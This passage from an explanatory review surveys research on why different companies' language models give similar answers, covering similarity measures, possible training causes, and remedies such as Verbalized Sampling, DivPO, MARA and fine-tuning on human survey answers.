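A value of 1 means that answers from different models are as close together as answers from a single model, and 0 means that they are as far apart as random answers. The table shows five of the measures.

| Distance measure | Within a model | Between models | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
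| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models say similar things in different words. The distances support this, but the contrast is smaller than N suggests. Randomly paired answers are mostly about different subjects, so any two answers on the same subject look close by the embedding measure. Closings depend much less on the subject, so random pairs of closings differ about as much as pairs from different models, and N for closings has to be near zero. Qiu and colleagues use N only as a rough ranking.

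Answers from different models were about 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model by the embedding measure. In roughly 40% of pairs from different models, one answer used headers and the other didn't, compared with 8% of pairs from the same model. A user who switches companies should therefore notice a change in format more easily than a change in ideas.

Embedding similarity only moderately tracked the same team's human ratings of shared meaning, which is a reason for caution about scores like those of Jiang and colleagues. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Shared meaning had the most effect on overall ratings, but shared form still had an effect after the team controlled for meaning. The team had edited some pairs to change their form but not their meaning, which may have made form matter more than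 it would in ordinary answers.

### Are models becoming more alike?

The answer depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The team measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers' models released around the same time. On Infinity-Chat requests, the distance fell slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. On a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, it fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. Both distances fell whichever model the team picked to represent each provider. However, each model answered each request only once, and on the unusual-uses test the team embedded each model's whole list as one text, so a shared way of writing lists could account for some of the change.

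Qiu and colleagues also found that embeddings of different models' answers moved 10% closer together between 2024 and 2026, while the distance in sentence-by-sentence content grew by 9.6%. Models became more alike in how much they used lists but less alike in length, vocabulary and closings. The distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it clearly changed. Answers from the same model, however, were more alike in newer models than in older ones on 17 of the 22 measures that clearly changed.

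This trend is based on only 15 open-weight models, one per year from each of five families. Their sizes and designs changed between releases, and Qiu and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the trend to any single factor. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

Parikh's data on one-word answers show no common direction either. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave answers closer to those of other models, while some recent Claude models moved further away. When Parikh compared releases of the same tier, such as small models with small models, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

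### More varied facts, within each model

Wright and colleagues found that factual claims became more diverse over about three years of releases in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI model families, but not in Qwen. The 2026 version of their study covers 27 models and 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. The team broke the models' 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped them by meaning.

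Every model was still less diverse than a Google search. The most diverse, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with at least 3,110 for the search results. Large models averaged about 186 fewer effective claims than medium-sized ones, and small models about 219 more. Wright and colleagues suspect large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Giving a model passages from search results raised the average from about 940 to about 1,600. The gains were larger for topics about the United States than for topics about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran the search from there.

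Wright and colleagues measured variety within each model, so their results don't contradict those of Jiang and colleagues. Two models could each make 2,000 different claims about the Berlin Wall, and the two sets of claims could be identical. The study also didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the added diversity may be errors.

Rising diversity is harder to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' finding that newer models repeat themselves more. The prompts may explain the discrepancy, since Qiu and colleagues repeated identical requests, whereas Wright and colleagues asked about each topic in 200 different ways, such as requesting an essay. A newer model might be more sensitive to wording and still give nearly the same answer whenever the wording stays the same.

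Language models can give a very narrow range of answers when a factual request is repeated. For *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked several leading models to prove that there are infinitely many primes. In ten attempts, the models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of those on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Each answer is acceptable, but a student who asks a second chatbot for another proof may well get Euclid's again.

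### Elias, Elara and a shared pool of names

Models can share a narrow pool of answers and still have different favourites, as character names in fiction show. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Under ordinary prompting, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. A model that chose evenly among about 14 names would have the same rate.

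Names such as Elara and Elias recurred across models, but each model had its own mix of names, which also varied by language. Hamilton and Mimno found a similar pattern in their 20,000 English stories. Nearly all the common names, jobs and places appeared in stories from all four developers' models, but at different rates. "Elias" was in 26.5% of the stories, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. Switching models may therefore replace Elias with Elara without making the hero's name much less predictable. The 7.3% figure is for each model separately, so it doesn't measure how often two different models pick the same name.

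### Did the models learn their favourites from the same web text?

Several causes could make different companies' models similar, and few studies can separate them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web data, similar model designs and similar training after the base model is built, but relies on earlier research for these explanations. Patel and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish shared data from common training techniques or from models learning from one another.

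If web text is responsible for the similarity, base models should already favour the same answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested this on three base models. Each prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, and the model then completed a metaphor. The table shows each model's most common comparison in 100 attempts.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
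|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

All three models agreed on two of the five topics, and their choices for hope were related. Without the assistant-like opening, their metaphors for time varied far more. This suggests that base models share preferences that appear only in some contexts.

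Parikh found further evidence in the probabilities that four base models gave to the most popular answers in each category. Each base model ranked the most common answer from the 105 models first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. These preferences existed before post-training.

The source of the preferences is less certain. Word frequency alone doesn't explain them. The winner was the model answer that appears most often in ordinary text in only 14 of 96 categories. Recent web text also contains a lot of chatbot writing, so a base model may already have learned from other companies' models. None of these studies trained similar models on different collections of text, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the training text.

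Liu studied answers to TruthfulQA and concludes that post-training, rather than pre-training, causes the sameness. Ten answers from Qwen3-14B's base model fell into an average of 9.3 groups, compared with 3.6 for the post-trained version. Both findings can be true because Liu grouped answers by wording and measured how much one model repeated itself, while Fortier and colleagues looked at which ideas different models produced most often. A base model's most common answer can be the same as other models' but appear only occasionally until post-training makes it the usual answer.

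### Imitating other models

SFT is a likely stage for this change, because its examples often come from other developers' models. Parikh followed OLMo 3.1 32B through its training stages. The base model matched the 105 models' most common answer 23% of the time, and the SFT version matched it 54% of the time. The base model never picked "serendipity" in about 200 attempts, but the SFT version picked it 14% of the time, more often than any other word.

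This is direct evidence about when a model moves towards the common answers, but weaker evidence that imitation is the reason. Some of the change came from SFT teaching the model to answer the question at all. "Serendipity" appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, and later training made it rarer again. An experiment by Fortier and colleagues also suggests that a few examples can't easily create a new favourite. They added one metaphor to a small SFT dataset, comparing time to a sandwich, and the trained model still preferred a river. Imitation can introduce new favourites, but it took five to seven copies to establish an implausible comparison.

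Related models share unusual answers. Parikh found that 56 of 93 models were most similar in their rarer answers to another model from their own family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. These links are consistent with shared training data and imitation, but they are strongest within families, so it remains uncertain how much imitation explains similarities between different companies' models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that text from other models may be part of the explanation, but say the cause is unclear because companies keep their training details private.

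Post-training can also make a model's answers less like those of other models. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 models descend from the same base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Training on the same web text therefore doesn't determine how similar models' answers will be.

### Shared raters, rewards and benchmarks

Companies might also make their models more alike by rewarding the same kinds of answer. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But the models' openings, closings and use of headers became less alike.

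This is the most direct evidence that preference training can bring two models' outputs closer in meaning. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both recipes, so the result may not apply to companies that use different raters and data. In Parikh's tests, DPO moved OLMo slightly towards words typical of other models and Tülu slightly away from them.

Studies of individual models have also found that preference training reduces variety, although they can't show that different models converge. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) measured conceptual diversity with tasks such as associating words with colours, and found that alignment reduced it.

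Companies that use language models as judges in training may pass the judges' shared tastes on to the models they train. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared 18 models with human readers and found that the models agreed with one another several times more than with the readers. Training with such judges would probably push different companies' models in the same direction, but the study didn't involve training any models.

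Parikh tested 25 models with the reasoning they do before answering switched on and off, which gives direct evidence of that setting's effect. With reasoning on, 22 of them gave more conventional answers. On average, their answers were about one and a half times as common among other models as when reasoning was off. Some of the similarity between chatbots may therefore come from companies choosing the same default setting.

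The claim that benchmarks make different companies' models more alike rests almost entirely on inference. A shared test of factual knowledge should make models agree more because it rewards the same correct answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, and still finds that more accurate models give the same answer more often. This could come from selecting versions on the same benchmarks, but also from similar training data or larger models learning the same misconceptions. A direct test would compare the versions that several companies released with the ones they rejected, to see whether selection made the companies'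 models more alike.

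## What widens the range again, and at what cost?

If different companies' chatbots tend to give the same answers, switching to another chatbot is unlikely to give a user something different. Some remedies change only the prompt or the sampling settings, so almost anyone can try them. Others change the preference data, the training objective or the examples a model imitates, which only people who train models can do.

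### Why a higher temperature recovers little

Raising the temperature makes the odds more even at every token, including the many places where only one token makes sense. Suppose the first word of a text to Sam has a 2% chance of starting a joke, and each later word has a 1% chance of being a mistake. If the model has two options at each step, a temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of a joke to 7% and the chance of a mistake to 4.5% per word. A 100-word text would then contain four or five mistakes on average instead of one.

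*Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) tested a temperature of 1.5 on stories by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-4B. Embedding diversity rose by at most 0.02, while quality scores fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points. An LLM judge's diversity ratings went up slightly for one model and down slightly for the other.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The prompt asks the model for five responses, each with an estimated probability, and tells it to sample them at random from the full distribution. They reason that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, whereas the most typical answer to a request for jokes with probabilities is a varied set.

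In one of the team's examples, a model asked to name a US state said California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12).

The team then compared asking for a single response, a plain list, and a list with probabilities on creative writing. The first three rows of the table give average embedding distance as a percentage. The last three give people's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 4, of how much the two responses in a pair differed.

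| Task and measure | Single response | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized Sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from single requests, as measured by embeddings. The plain list alone achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. People saw a larger benefit from the probabilities than the embeddings showed, at least for poems and stories, where they rated the plain list only slightly more varied than single responses.

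The embedding scores don't show that two users will get different jokes. The team collected 30 responses per prompt, in six batches of five. If every batch had contained the same five jokes, only about one in six pairs of responses would have matched, and the score would still have been high.

The method also uses more computation, because the model writes five responses when the user may need only one. Quality dropped for the smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it drops for any model if the list is too long. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Having the model reason before writing the list raised the poem score to 25.8 and avoided the loss of quality in the larger models.

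### How the prompts did in later tests

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* compared Verbalized Sampling, which asks the model to give a probability with each response, with a plain request for 20 responses representing "diverse instructional values". For GPT-5.2's mathematics problems, the average embedding similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.39 with Verbalized Sampling and to 0.40 with the plain request, so asking for probabilities added almost nothing here. Problems written by people scored 0.35.

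Some of the new variety was superficial. When the researchers replaced names and numbers with placeholders, a quarter to a half of the frontier models' improvement in word overlap on mathematics problems disappeared. Across all the models, the two prompts reduced the share of problems that required only computation from 81% to 64%, compared with 49% for human authors. Problems in which students had to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained about as rare.

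Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that requesting all the answers in one prompt gave more varied sets than requesting one or two at a time. A cheaper approach keeps the requests separate. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) asked each model to make every answer different from the other answers the task could produce. Diversity rose by 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a quality measure also improved. The models used only about 10% more tokens. The gains are small, but they apply to someone who asks once and reads one answer.

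### Can a prompt undo what training did?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that post-trained models keep much of the base model's variety and that the right prompt can bring it out. They tested this by having the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models write poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, or 23.8% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling prompts, it stayed near 30% throughout post-training, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

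Karouzos and colleagues switched off the written reasoning of Olmo 3's Think models, left the request unchanged, and concluded that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". They measured how much separate answers to an ordinary request vary, whereas Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured what happens when a model is asked for a set of answers. The two findings seem opposed but are compatible, because a model can answer almost identically every time and still be able to list alternatives.

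The two results are therefore compatible, although the Olmo 3 experiment doesn't support a claim about every possible prompt. The other studies give some support for the word "alone". Verbalized Sampling recovered only two thirds of the base model's diversity in poems, though some of the missing third may be bad poetry. Prompts also did little for the rarest kinds of mathematics problem.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a post-trained model's layers to their state before post-training. On open-ended questions, this made answers more diverse in all three model families tested, while most answers stayed correct. Combining the method with Verbalized Sampling worked better than Verbalized Sampling alone. The method requires the weights from before and after post-training, which companies with closed models don't provide.

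Liu, Xu and colleagues instead trained a router, a small program that chooses which of 18 open models should answer each prompt. They scored each set of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. On prompts from real chatbot users, the best single model scored 23.8% and the router 26.3%, while choosing the best model for every prompt would have scored 33.0%. On a second set of prompts, the router's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Using the router also requires keeping all 18 models available.

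### Preferring rare good answers

Developers can also widen the range by changing which pairs of responses a model learns from. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) samples many responses to a prompt, scores them, and pairs a rare high-scoring response with a common low-scoring one. DPO training on these pairs makes the rare high-scoring response more likely.

Suppose a model writes eight texts to Sam: five warm apologies, one joke and two curt cancellations. If the apologies and the joke score well, DivPO selects the joke as the preferred response and a curt cancellation as the rejected one. A method that always chose the highest-scoring response would probably pick an apology. Song classifies DivPO as a filter that preserves rare, high-quality responses. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* cites the original DivPO work as finding more variety in invented personas and creative writing.

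DivPO depends on the score that separates good responses from poor ones. If the reward model scores the joke too low, DivPO never selects it as the preferred response. If the reward model scores a strange response too high, DivPO is especially likely to select it, because strange responses are rare.

A simpler way to build preference pairs is to label human text as preferred over model text. In the teaching study, training two small models this way lowered average embedding similarity by 16%. But for essay feedback, the two kinds of text differed so much in style that the models learned to tell them apart almost immediately. After the same training on mathematics, only 76% of the problems Llama 3.1 8B wrote were solvable.

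An agent, which carries out a task over many steps, may succeed by one route when others would also have worked. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, collect alternatives by returning to a point partway through a successful attempt, having a stronger model suggest different actions, and carrying each one through to the end. This gives several routes from the same point, each labelled as a success or a failure.

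Training then aims for a set ratio between the successful routes:

q(route) ∝ π₀(route)^0.5

If the reference model π₀ samples one successful route nine times as often as another, the target ratio between them is 3 to 1. Successful routes always rank above failed ones, as in ordinary DPO.

Ko and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds, BabyAI and BabaIsAI, and a simulated online shop. The method had the best combination of task success and distinct successful strategies among the training methods they compared, including two adapted from DivPO. All the methods trained on the same collected routes, so the advantage came from the training target. The collection step also raised the method's success rate by 5 percentage points in BabyAI and 16 in BabaIsAI.

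The trained model also recovered better when the researchers replaced one of its actions. However, they used an expert model with 122 billion parameters to collect data for a model with 1.7 billion. The task also has to let developers return to an earlier point and try again, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible on a live website.

### Changing what training aims for

The usual RLHF objective can favour a narrow set of answers even with perfect data, so some researchers change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the condition under which the best achievable model gives two responses the same probability:

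r(A) + β log π₀(A) = r(B) + β log π₀(B)

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) adjusts the rewards so that the best achievable model would write every good response equally often. It picks an anchor, a good response that the reference model writes often, and raises the rewards of rarer good responses to offset their lower probability. If the anchor is 15 times as likely as another correct solution and β is 0.1, the rarer solution needs an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27. When no response is good enough, the target stays close to the reference model.

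GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, the formula equalises the probabilities of exact texts rather than ideas, so if one good idea has a thousand phrasings and another has ten, the first ends up a hundred times as common. The bonus is also largest for the least likely texts, so a garbled response that the reward model wrongly scores as good gets a large bonus.

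Sinha and colleagues correct for popularity more directly, dividing each reward by the share of attempts in the group that reach the same outcome. Suppose six of eight correct attempts reach outcome A and two reach outcome B. If each original reward is 1, each A attempt receives 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B attempt receives 1/0.25, or 4, so both outcomes receive 8 in total. In theory, training converges to a point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

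In a two-dimensional grid world with several equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO went mostly to one of them. The corrected version reached them all, and its distance from the ideal distribution was about a ninth of ordinary GRPO's. In four dimensions, the distance fell by only 29%. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse in reasoning and molecule design, with performance at least as good as before.

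The correction works only if some outcomes repeat. If all eight attempts are different texts, each has a frequency of one in eight, so every reward grows by the same factor and GRPO's rescaling cancels the change. To avoid this, developers would first have to group texts by meaning. Making probability proportional to reward also keeps mediocre answers common. If one answer earned a reward of 1 and 100 others each earned 0.1, the best answer would appear only 9% of the time.

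Preference-matching RLHF is designed to reproduce the split among raters. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y | x), which is larger for responses that the model seldom writes. The best achievable model then gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. If raters split 60:40 between two texts, the model produces them in the same ratio. In experiments on OPT and Llama models, the method improved agreement with human preferences by 29% to 41% over standard RLHF, on a measure its developers chose.

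Without a reference model, however, the vast number of meaningless texts could together take up much of the probability, so language models need a modified version. The method also inherits the reward model's mistakes. For the three texts to Sam, it would produce the apology more often than the joke, although most raters preferred the joke.

In a review of remedies, Skobelev and colleagues describe another approach, which splits the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards unpredictability and one that keeps the model close to the reference model. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the optimal model's probabilities are proportional to π₀^0.1 · e^r, where π₀ is the reference model's probability and r is the reward. A 15:1 imbalance between equally good answers shrinks to about 1.3:1, but a text with the same reward that was a million times less likely under the reference model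 also becomes only about four times less likely. Developers who want to even out the good answers therefore have to limit how much they raise the probability of very unlikely text.

Some methods change how training compares the model with its target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term to GRPO that compares each attempt's share of its group's probability with a share based on its reward. On optimisation problems such as route planning, average solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%, and mathematics scores rose by 2.0%. These performance gains don't directly measure range, and the new term can only protect solutions that appear in the group. The forward-KL method of Li, Zhou and colleagues avoids this limit by training on answers from the original model, and it improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The original model doesn't have to keep running during training.

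### Keeping more than one score

Developers can also keep the disagreement between raters instead of averaging it away. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, learns separate rewards for groups of raters with different preferences and then trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

Training a model for the worst-served group protects minorities but doesn't necessarily widen the range. The 40% who find the joke to Sam rude rank it last, so the model would still favour the apology and give everyone the same kind of text.

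A reward model that predicts a spread of scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues trained, can show developers that people disagree about a text such as a joke. To make the outputs more varied, developers would still have to send different texts to different users or offer a choice. Sending different texts requires some knowledge of each user, and offering a choice gives the user more to read.

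### Learning from many people's answers

All these changes to the objective are meant to stop reward training from narrowing a model. Skobelev and colleagues instead trained models to imitate many people's answers to the same question. They fine-tuned four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen, on answers to three social surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer to a survey question.

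The table shows typical collision ratios for the General Social Survey, a survey of US adults that began in 1972. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats answers more than people in that group do. The middle column gives the highest ratio across all training set sizes.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest during the experiment | With the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
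| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. But small training sets could make the ratio worse. Qwen3.5 2B started with almost exactly the right diversity and lost more than half of it before recovering.

A model can have a ratio of 1 without giving the same answers as people in the same proportions, so the team also measured how much of the model's probability would have to move to match people's answers. Before fine-tuning, the typical share was 32% to 76%. After fine-tuning on the most data, it was between 6% and 11%. For respondents whose answers weren't used in training, the typical ratios were still between 1.01 and 1.08.

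The team repeated the experiment with CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models' programs were less varied in structure than people's, and the Qwen models' were more varied. Training on accepted human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level, increasing variety in the Gemma models and reducing it in the Qwen models.

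The theory behind the experiments is a limit on how far a model's diversity can be from its target's:

| C(target) − C(model) | ≤ √KL( target ‖ model )

C is the collision probability, or the average similarity of two responses on a scale of 0 to 1. The proof treats C as an average over pairs of responses. If the model and the target have similar distributions of pairs, their values of C must also be close, and a standard inequality bounds the difference using the KL divergence. For example, if the target has four equally common answers, its C is 0.25. If the divergence is 0.01, the model's C must be between 0.15 and 0.35, so its effective number of answers is between 2.9 and 6.7.

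SFT reduces this divergence because its loss equals the divergence from the examples' source plus a constant. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the divergence approaches zero, and so does the gap in diversity.

Reward training instead moves a model towards π*, the best achievable model under the reward and the penalty, and π* need not resemble any group of people. If people split 60:40 between two texts, their collision probability is 0.52. With equal reference probabilities and a β of 0.1, the collision probability of π* is above 0.95, and the gap would remain even with unlimited data. The experiments therefore don't show that RLHF would preserve diversity if developers collected more ratings.

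The limit is also of little use for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and the formula then allows any difference. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the limit isn't informative for their programs, so the evidence for those comes from the experiment.

The main drawback is the amount of human-written data required. Surveys and programming contests supply many people's answers to the same question, but researchers have few such collections for everyday requests, such as a text cancelling dinner with Sam. In the teaching study, researchers trained two small models on only about half of their human-written material and tested them on curriculum units and essay assignments the models had not seen. Embedding similarity fell by 21% on average but stayed 30% above the human level. Only 75% of the feedback comments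 were still accurate or relevant enough to pass, and the models relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

### Which tasks should have one answer?

A method that widens the range of outputs on every task will also widen it where people want one answer. Prompt writers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) wanted consistency for facts and variety for creative writing. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) develops this distinction by dividing tasks into eight kinds and specifying what should vary in each.

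| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The result |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable, energy-saving room | The approach |
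| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, form and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

Their method has the model classify a prompt and then adds an instruction about what should vary. They tested it on 344 prompts, with five responses to each. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the task-specific instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave a single answer. On mathematics problems, the task-specific instruction produced two or three different methods, while general requests for diversity didn't produce different methods.

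Jain and colleagues also question whether diversity has to reduce quality. When they measured GPT-4o's diversity by vocabulary and its quality with a reward model, they found a clear trade-off. The trade-off almost disappeared when they used LLM judges that were given what should vary and graded quality against a checklist for each prompt, though it remained more noticeable for open-weight models. The judges were three of the models that had generated the responses, so they may have overrated quality. In a check with 22 people and 105 pairs of responses, the judges' decisions about whether two responses differed closely matched the majority view, with rank correlations of at least 0.90.

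In this system, the researchers decide what should vary in each kind of task, and the model classifies each prompt as one of those kinds. The commercial models classified about 85% of prompts correctly, and the open-weight models only about 50%. Mistakes can be serious. For example, a question about whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain medicine looks like a request for advice, but answering it with a range of viewpoints could be dangerous.

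Even a correct classification doesn't settle what the user wants. Someone asking for a Mother's Day gift may want ten ideas or one firm recommendation, and the same request could mean either. Users can say which they prefer, but if they don't, they get the developer's default.
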